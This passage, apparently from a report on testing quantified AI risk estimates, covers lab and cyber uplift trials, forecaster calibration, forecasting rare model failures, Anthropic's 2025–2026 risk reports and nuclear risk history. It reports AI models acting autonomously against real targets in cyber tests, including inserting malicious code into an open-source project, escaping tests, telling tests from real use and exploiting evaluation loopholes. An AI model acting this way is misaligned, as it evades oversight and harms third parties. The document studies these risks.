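Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in biology, ran the largest trial of the next link. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

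Participants worked alone, with materials chosen for safety, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

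Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the result depends heavily on chance. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio of its success rate to the other group's from 0.79 to 1.38.

The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

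Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

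Participants with AI also got further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (Active Site, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). This difference was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. With more time, some of those who got further might have finished, but the trial can't show how many.

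The usefulness of these results for a safety case depends on the size of effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning a trial around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The interval from the pooled analysis excludes an effect that large. But in the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, expected harm rises in proportion to the chance of success, so smaller effects also change the estimate. If R₀ is the expected yearly harm without AI, a ratio of 0.74 would mean that AI lowers the harm by 0.26 × R₀, and a ratio of 2.62 would mean that AI raises it by 1.62 × R₀. The trial does not settle whether the uplift is positive, and it provides no estimate of R₀.

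An earlier pilot was far too small to settle the matter. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a simpler task. Three of the five people with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck.

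Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should record in detail how AI helps or misleads its users rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect. Detailed observation may be better for finding out where safeguards would help. But a quantified safety case needs an estimate of the effect and its range, which only large trials can supply.

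### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

The computer and laboratory studies measured different things, which may explain why the intervals for their main results do not overlap. The computer study's interval starts at 2.63, just above the end of the pooled laboratory interval at 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

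That can't be the whole explanation. If the chance of success in the laboratory is the chance of a good plan multiplied by the chance of carrying it out, then quadrupling the first factor quadruples the product, however unskilled the person is. The gain must have shrunk at some step before the final result.

One possible reason is that the internet group could already plan much of the work. The computer study used difficult questions, which left much room for improvement. In the laboratory, people had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and online videos, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Suppose 60% of novices could make a workable plan from the internet alone. AI could then multiply that rate by 1.7 at most.

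The AI models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on one core task, which began with a planning decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed this stage and 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle.

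According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. Nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with a better plan, but mistakes by the AI models probably explain part of the disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

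Heavier use of AI also did not predict success in the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this. They suspect that many novices did not know how to get good answers or recognise wrong ones. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory. With more time, people might learn to use the models better, and other developers might build tools that make the models easier to use.

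People often call the mismatch between test results and real performance the evaluation gap. In the laboratory trial, benchmarks overstated what novices could do with AI. Tests can also understate capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. A modeller therefore can't correct for the gap by multiplying every benchmark result by the same factor.

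### What forecasters expected

Before the study's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

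| | Internet only | With AI | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.00 | +8 points |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | +10 points |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | +15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the actual success rates, the virologists' were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. The groups were small, however, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists overestimated the internet group's success rate by a factor of about 4.5 and the AI group's by nearly 8.

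The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on how much AI multiplies success. The virologists' two medians imply a ratio of 1.33, which is much closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' 2.00. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. The virologists may have had a reasonable idea of how much chatbots help while greatly overestimating what novices can do in eight weeks. A risk model needs both quantities. A model using these virologists' baseline would have overstated the expected harm without AI about 4.5-fold, assuming the other inputs were right.

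### What one missed forecast shows about calibration

One trial is too little evidence to show whether the forecasters are well calibrated. All 77 respondents were predicting the same trial, so a single surprise about the difficulty of the tasks could make all their forecasts wrong. Parry and colleagues also scored forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes, but luck in one trial can affect the scores on all the questions about it.

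A proper test would need many separate trials. If forecasters gave well-calibrated 90% ranges for 20 unrelated trials, about 18 of the results should fall inside them. Running that many trials would take a long time at the pace of the Active Site trial, which took a team of four more than a year to set up and run.

The virologists' inaccurate forecast is still a reason for caution about expert elicitation, because the question was close to their own field and the outcome was only months away. Estimates of how often secret attackers succeed are unlikely to be more accurate.

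Experts can also err on the unsafe side, by underestimating how fast AI capabilities grow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

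### From laboratory results to outbreak risk

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best had a median of 0.18%.

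Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that they had become more accurate, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

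The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026. If 5% of participants succeeded with the internet and 25% with AI, a fivefold uplift, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

A simple calculation reproduces these answers fairly well. If novices account for a third of the outbreak risk, and the risk they pose grows in proportion to their success rate, then a fivefold increase in their success raises the total risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 1.2%. Nobody asked the forecasters whether they reasoned this way, but the example shows why a fivefold uplift in the laboratory need not mean a fivefold rise in the total risk.

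The conversion is not very stable, however. The median forecaster first gave a probability of 0.3% while expecting 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025. When forecasters imagined nearly the same success rate in 2026, the median estimate was 0.7%. These estimates don't have to match, because medians from different questions can be inconsistent and a high rate in 2026 would be more alarming after a poor result in 2025. Even so, the choice between these conversions could more than double the risk estimate in a safety case.

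### Newer AI systems and cyberattacks

The Active Site results apply to AI systems from mid-2025. According to the co-author's post for METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, one extra success changes the result by 1.3 percentage points, so the actual figure could easily fall outside that range by chance.

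Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more capable at laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes tests by the AI Security Institute in which non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible laboratory protocols as those with only the internet. That result concerns written plans, but in work for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, an AI model wrote a protocol and successfully ran it on a laboratory robot. Such robots could remove some of the practical difficulties that novices faced in the Active Site trial.

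Cybersecurity trials can go out of date quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run for RAND with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. The uplift from AI in completing a whole attack was mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

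On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical skills. AI helped novices most with the first questions, and this early help may have given them the basic knowledge or motivation to continue. Unlike the models in the Active Site trial, some of these models refused requests. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

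RAND published this trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the same challenges with newer AI agents that could run commands themselves. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions without any real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

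This shows that a person's difficulty in using a chatbot matters much less when an AI agent can do the work itself, although it was not a second trial with human participants and the simulated systems had no defenders who could respond. A safety case that relied on the first trial would have been seriously out of date within a month of its publication.

It is also unclear who benefits most from AI agents. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking competition. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the teams might explain some of the results.

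Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the time between trials with a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n

Each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. Researchers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a preset limit. The idea is sensible, but a single large laboratory trial is not enough to estimate even one weight reliably. A formula based on chatbot trials could also fail for agents, as the cyber results suggest.

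### Predicting rare bad outputs from small samples

Another part of the chain is how badly an AI model will behave on its worst inputs, which developers can test much more often. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test with a million prompts will probably miss it, but a deployment with ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred such prompts. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined when it works.

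The method gives every test prompt a risk score that measures how close the AI model came to failing, such as a score based on the probability of a harmful answer. The scores can be informative even if no test prompt caused a failure. Let S(τ) be the share of prompts that score above τ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

The developer fits this straight line to the highest test scores and extends it. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is then

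Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

In a made-up example with 1,000 test prompts, one prompt in 10 scores above 1, one in 100 above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3. Extending the line predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will score above 5. If the AI model fails at scores above 5, the developer should expect about ten failures per million prompts, even though none occurred in the test.

The developer can check this forecast right away, unlike a forecast of a catastrophe. They make the forecast from a small sample of prompts, run the AI model on a much larger sample, and compare the highest scores with the line. Repeating this with different samples builds a record of errors.

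Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into several parts. One is noise, because the highest scores in a small sample depend on luck. This noise tends to make the forecast somewhat too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. Another part comes from the distribution of the scores. The forecast will be too low if very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high if they are less common.

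The most dangerous error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In the example, suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that always produces a score of 8. The 1,000 test prompts would have a 95% chance of including none of these, while a million deployment prompts would include about 50. The line would still predict a score of 6, and the developer couldn't detect the error from the test results.

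The forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used chatbot users' messages that had been marked as toxic, and measured the probability that each AI model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

To fix this, they change the AI model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small sample and a large one, forecast the worst scores in the large sample from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become more predictable by behaving badly more often, so they only allow adjustments that would lower a risk score.

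They tried this on a game in which an AI model must never reveal a password. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on prompts not used in training, compared with less than sixfold for training that only lowered the risk. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the reduction was 14-fold. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the median reduction in the example model was only 3.3-fold.

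These forecasts come closer to being testable for calibration than anything else in the chain. However, they apply to prompts like those in the test, while an attacker searches for the rare prompts that work. They also cover only the model's answer, not what anyone does with it.

### From performance to harm

Researchers cannot ethically test the final link directly, so they have to use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking how well performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They suggest, as an example, that the prediction should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance. This is a low standard, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Even a much better result would apply only to the safe tasks compared, and researchers would still have to assume that the dangerous task resembles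 those tasks.

Real harm also depends on steps the trials left out. The volunteers in the Active Site trial received hourly pay, a stocked laboratory and separate tasks with clear goals. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, and they did not need to have any intent to hurt people.

For harm that already happens, such as fraud and cybercrime, researchers could in principle compare the amount of AI-assisted crime with what a risk model predicted, but the necessary data are scarce. Bengio and colleagues report that cases of scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are is limited. In cybersecurity, Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat analysts build a widely accessible database of correlations between the misuse of AI and malicious cyber activity.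 Modellers could use this database to check whether attacks increase after AI models become better at helping with them, though other changes in crime or defence could produce the same pattern.

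## What deployment and incidents show about earlier estimates

Events after an AI system's release can provide evidence for or against its developer's earlier risk estimates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several risk reports since 2025 on overlapping risks, so readers can compare its earlier conclusions with what happened next. Those conclusions are verbal ratings such as "very low", without probabilities.

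### The ratings from 2025 to 2026

In the first report, a practice exercise titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because they were not arguing that the risk met a threshold set in advance. Later events therefore could not show that the pilot had missed one.

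Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four risks. A second edition followed on 14 August, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, goes through the new ratings.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main reason for the revision or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" | Incidents in cybersecurity tests |
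| Automated research and development | "Very low" | "Low" | The clearest tests no longer register improvements |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low" | Contractors used models without biological filters |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | "Low", with substantial uncertainty | No change in rating |

Even the number of ratings that rose is disputable. rud.is reports two increases and says the rating for automated research stayed at "low". Anthropic's February table listed that risk as "very low", but the text below it described all four risks as "low". If "low" includes "very low", a reader can't tell whether Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk or only the wording.

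The scale also did not show an increase in risk that Anthropic itself reported. Between the two reports, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the rating as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the category stayed the same.

Anthropic also changed what its risk labels covered. In February, its definition of sabotage included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August it excluded honest mistakes, according to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The threshold for novel weapons had applied to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic judged that its models did not meet the new threshold but acknowledged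 that they may give relevant attackers significant uplift, so they might have met the old one.

### The contractors without filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI filters that block answers likely to help someone make a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test its models and rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

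Anthropic later had an AI model search the contractors' side of these conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

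Anthropic nevertheless changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely. It made the correction after learning that one of the assumptions behind the rating had been false from the start, not in response to an attack.

The February report shows that this assumption was far off. It listed the people who could use the models without biological filters: up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, government staff with security clearances, and "a few hundred total users" elsewhere. The contractors outnumbered the life sciences users and the few hundred others combined by almost five to one. Anthropic vetted the exempt users itself but left outside vendors to vet the contractors, and it now believes an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those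 vendors.

Finding no misuse among the 50,000 contractors is weak evidence about the danger. If the search would have caught any serious attempt, the 3/n bound puts the rate of attempts at no more than about 1 in 17,000 people. But would-be attackers may be far rarer than that. If one person in a million would try to make such a weapon, a group of 50,000 would have only a 5% chance of including even one, with or without the filters.

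### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". One of these disclosures came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had removed the usual safeguards from several AI models and given them internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. According to rud.is, a model acted on its own against real targets in ten of those runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

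The tests took place after 15 July, the cut-off date for the August report, and Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts. It wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because of increased uncertainty. This resembles the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend, in which a reader adds risk to allow for a flaw in the argument. Without numbers, nobody can check whether Anthropic added enough risk. Senior staff disagreed about the decision, according to a review that Anthropic commissioned from Mythos 5 and published with the report.

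The argument behind the rating has the form of a calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that appears across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

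Anthropic rates these factors in words, which for known misalignment are "high", "low" and "low". As an illustration, suppose "high" is 1 and harm is measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe. If "low" means 1 in 10, the product is 1 in 100. If it means 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 10,000. A tenfold difference in the meaning of "low" changes the risk estimate a hundredfold because two of the factors are rated "low".

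Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and thezvi points out that the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. On that reading, the arguments never supported an overall rating of "very low". He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but notes that these terms have no strict definitions, so he and Anthropic may disagree about the risk or only about the word.

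### Right conclusions from weak arguments

METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to unpublished material. In the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers graded each major claim separately for the evidence, the reasoning and their own agreement. They found significant but non-critical problems with the evidence and reasoning for the main conclusion, but still agreed with it. They described the risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" later in the review. They also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Readers who knew this in advance could tell which later events should change the rating.

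Anthropic's next sabotage assessment, published separately from the February Risk Report, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed it and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

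METR (2026) was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. The section relied heavily on a small staff survey, in which estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the "very low" risk rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, suggested that the model could not do so.

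The conclusion of a weak argument may still be true for reasons the argument leaves out. METR doubted that Anthropic's argument was sound (A in the notation of Ord and colleagues), but judged from its own evidence that the risk if the argument fails, P(X|not A), was still very low.

Some of this evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. A developer can't use such evidence in a safety case for release, but can use it to decide whether to keep the system in service. METR's agreement also applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It gives no reason to trust the same survey for a stronger model, because a survey that was right about a clearly weak model might give the same answer when the model is no longer too weak. By August, Anthropic was less confident about automated research than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to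 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### What weeks without an incident show

How much those weeks could reassure METR depends on the kind of incident in question. If incidents occur independently at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). The table gives this chance for five weeks and for a full year.

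| True rate of the event | Chance of none in five weeks | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| Once a month | 32% | 0.0006% |
| Once a year | 91% | 37% |
| Once in 100 years | 99.9% | 99% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Five weeks without an incident are strong evidence against a failure that people would notice every week, but almost no evidence about the rate of catastrophes. Someone who initially considers rates of one catastrophe in 100 years and one in 1,000 years equally likely would, after those five weeks, raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 50.02%.

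The rate of lesser failures can help estimate the rate of catastrophes if the two are connected. Suppose one in every 1,000 noticeable failures would grow into a catastrophe. Five weeks without a noticeable failure would then imply, with 95% confidence, at most about 31 such failures a year and a catastrophe rate of at most about 3% a year. A full year without one would lower the latter limit to 0.3%. But nobody has measured the share of failures that would become catastrophes. If it were one in 100, both limits on the catastrophe rate would be ten times higher.

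There could also be no connection at all. thezvi expects that a capable AI model might wait to use a harmful strategy until it seemed likely to work, possibly long after the model became able to carry it out. Such a model would produce few minor incidents beforehand.

Weeks of public use are much more informative about capability, because many people try a new model and have reasons to publicise anything remarkable it does. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research in some field, and an 80% chance that somebody would have reported this within a few weeks if it could. If no report appears, the reviewer's estimate should fall from 10% to about 2%. METR's conclusion about automated research is stronger than an inference from the absence of catastrophes because it rests partly on this kind of reasoning.

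All of this evidence covers only incidents that somebody noticed. The contractors were still using unfiltered models during the weeks that METR described as free of major incidents. The missing filtering concerned biological weapons and METR was reviewing sabotage, so it doesn't directly undermine METR's conclusion, but it shows that a serious failure of safeguards can last for months without appearing in any incident record.

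### Which estimates could have been wrong

No event between 2025 and late 2026 could have shown that rating the risk of catastrophe "very low" was wrong. The rating has no number or time period, and even a catastrophe would be compatible with a very low probability. Some of the statements supporting the ratings were more specific.

The clearest earlier estimate was Anthropic's 2025 prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its most protected models would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of none in the previous six months or more. This is consistent with the prediction, but because the prediction included "or less", a long run without jailbreaks could not have counted against it, even if the predicted frequency was much too high.

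Anthropic added in a footnote that it would treat any period when its output filters were down as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare. On the contractor platforms, the filters were off every day for eleven months. The prediction was not strictly false, because it concerned jailbreaks that the public could find. But as an estimate of how often the filters would fail on those platforms, it would have been wrong by a factor of five to ten.

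Anthropic also judged it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would exploit a trusted user's exemption, for example by stealing the key that gives access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain such a key, which gave access to Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. The contractors used a different route from the one Anthropic had described and were not known to be planning an attack, so the event is only weak evidence that "unlikely" was too optimistic.

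Agent incidents at other companies have weakened some of the reasons Anthropic gave for its ratings of its own models, though they don't contradict the ratings themselves. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from tests several times, and one series of failures led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. thezvi thinks most of the damage, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. If so, a risk model that covers only intentional harm would omit much of it. Anthropic had argued that the severe misalignment it could create in experiments would not arise in models without deliberate training. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports that Anthropic became less confident of this after the Hugging Face incident.

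The August report contains a few probabilities for the risk that someone develops and uses a novel weapon far deadlier than Covid-19. thezvi gives the ranges as 1–10% that each potential attacker makes an attempt, 1–10% that an attempt succeeds, and 5–20% per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 200,000 per attacker, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. With ten potential attackers, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates he cites from the report.

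These estimates are specific enough to be wrong, but only a catastrophe could provide much evidence against them. The highest is 400 times the lowest, yet a decade without an attack would be almost as likely under the highest (98%) as under the lowest (99.995%), so it would favour the lowest by odds of only 1.02 to 1. thezvi considers even the highest estimate, 1 in 50, too low and finds the estimate for accidental use especially implausible, given the history of such accidents.

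### Incident counts as a test of cyber risk models

Minor incidents happen often enough to count, so analysts could in principle use them to test the cyber risk models. To compare a count with a predicted rate, they also need to know how many opportunities there were for an incident. In the AI Security Institute's test, models acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Treating the runs as comparable gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, so a few days of testing produced a usable estimate for that challenge.

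Anthropic searched past evaluations and found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 1 in 47,000. This is almost 4,000 times lower than the institute's rate, even though both rates concern AI models that acted against real systems during tests. The institute had removed safeguards and repeated a single challenge, which explains some of the difference. The rest may depend on what Anthropic counted. thezvi describes the 141,006 as runs in which a model had unintended internet access. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office describes them as the runs the company reviewed, and asks which models, evaluations and dates they cover and whether there were other incidents. If only 1% of the runs gave a model a chance to reach a real target, the rate per opportunity would be 1 in 470.

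Public databases have a different bias. The OECD's monitor collects news about AI incidents and hazards, and one entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of the August risk report. Counting every entry as a separate harmful event would partly measure how much journalists write about AI. It would also make developers that disclose their failures look more dangerous than those that don't.

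Developers' records of misuse are closer to what the cyber models predict, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases chosen because they were notable or new. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases can show that criminals use AI in a particular way, which helps modellers choose scenarios, but not how often they do so. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none involved Anthropic's strongest models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but criminals also had fewer opportunities to misuse them, because the models were newer and Anthropic restricted access to some of them.

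Changes in reporting can easily outweigh the effect an analyst is looking for. Suppose a risk model predicts that the number of AI-enabled attacks will rise by half in a year. Over the same year, investigators get better at recognising AI's involvement and identify it in 30% of the cases where it played a part, up from 10%. The number of recorded AI-enabled attacks would triple even if the true number stayed the same, and would rise 4.5-fold if the prediction were correct. A more reliable test would be to investigate a random sample of attacks each year, using the same methods throughout, though this would still miss attacks that victims never report.

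## The record of quantified risk assessment in other industries

Engineers have estimated the probability of rare disasters for decades. A few industries have since had enough accidents to compare with the estimates, and nuclear power has the longest such record.

### Fault trees and event trees

Most nuclear risk estimates come from two kinds of diagram. One of them, the fault tree, starts with a failure, such as the loss of all cooling pumps, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. If two pumps each fail to start one time in 100, and fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000.

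An event tree works forwards from an initial problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and both pumps then fail one time in 10,000, this path leads to an accident once in ten million years. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage. SaferAI's chain of attack stages is like one path through an event tree.

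Multiplying probabilities can quickly produce tiny numbers. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them, an example of what engineers call a common-cause failure.

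### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators at first distrusted quantified risk estimates. In the 1960s a contractor put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the Atomic Energy Commission found this impossibly optimistic. In 1972 the Commission started a much larger study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. By the time the final report appeared in 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator.

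The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). For the 100 reactors then expected in the United States, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The NRC praised the study as realistic, but members of Congress complained that its summary made the results look too certain. In response, the NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study.

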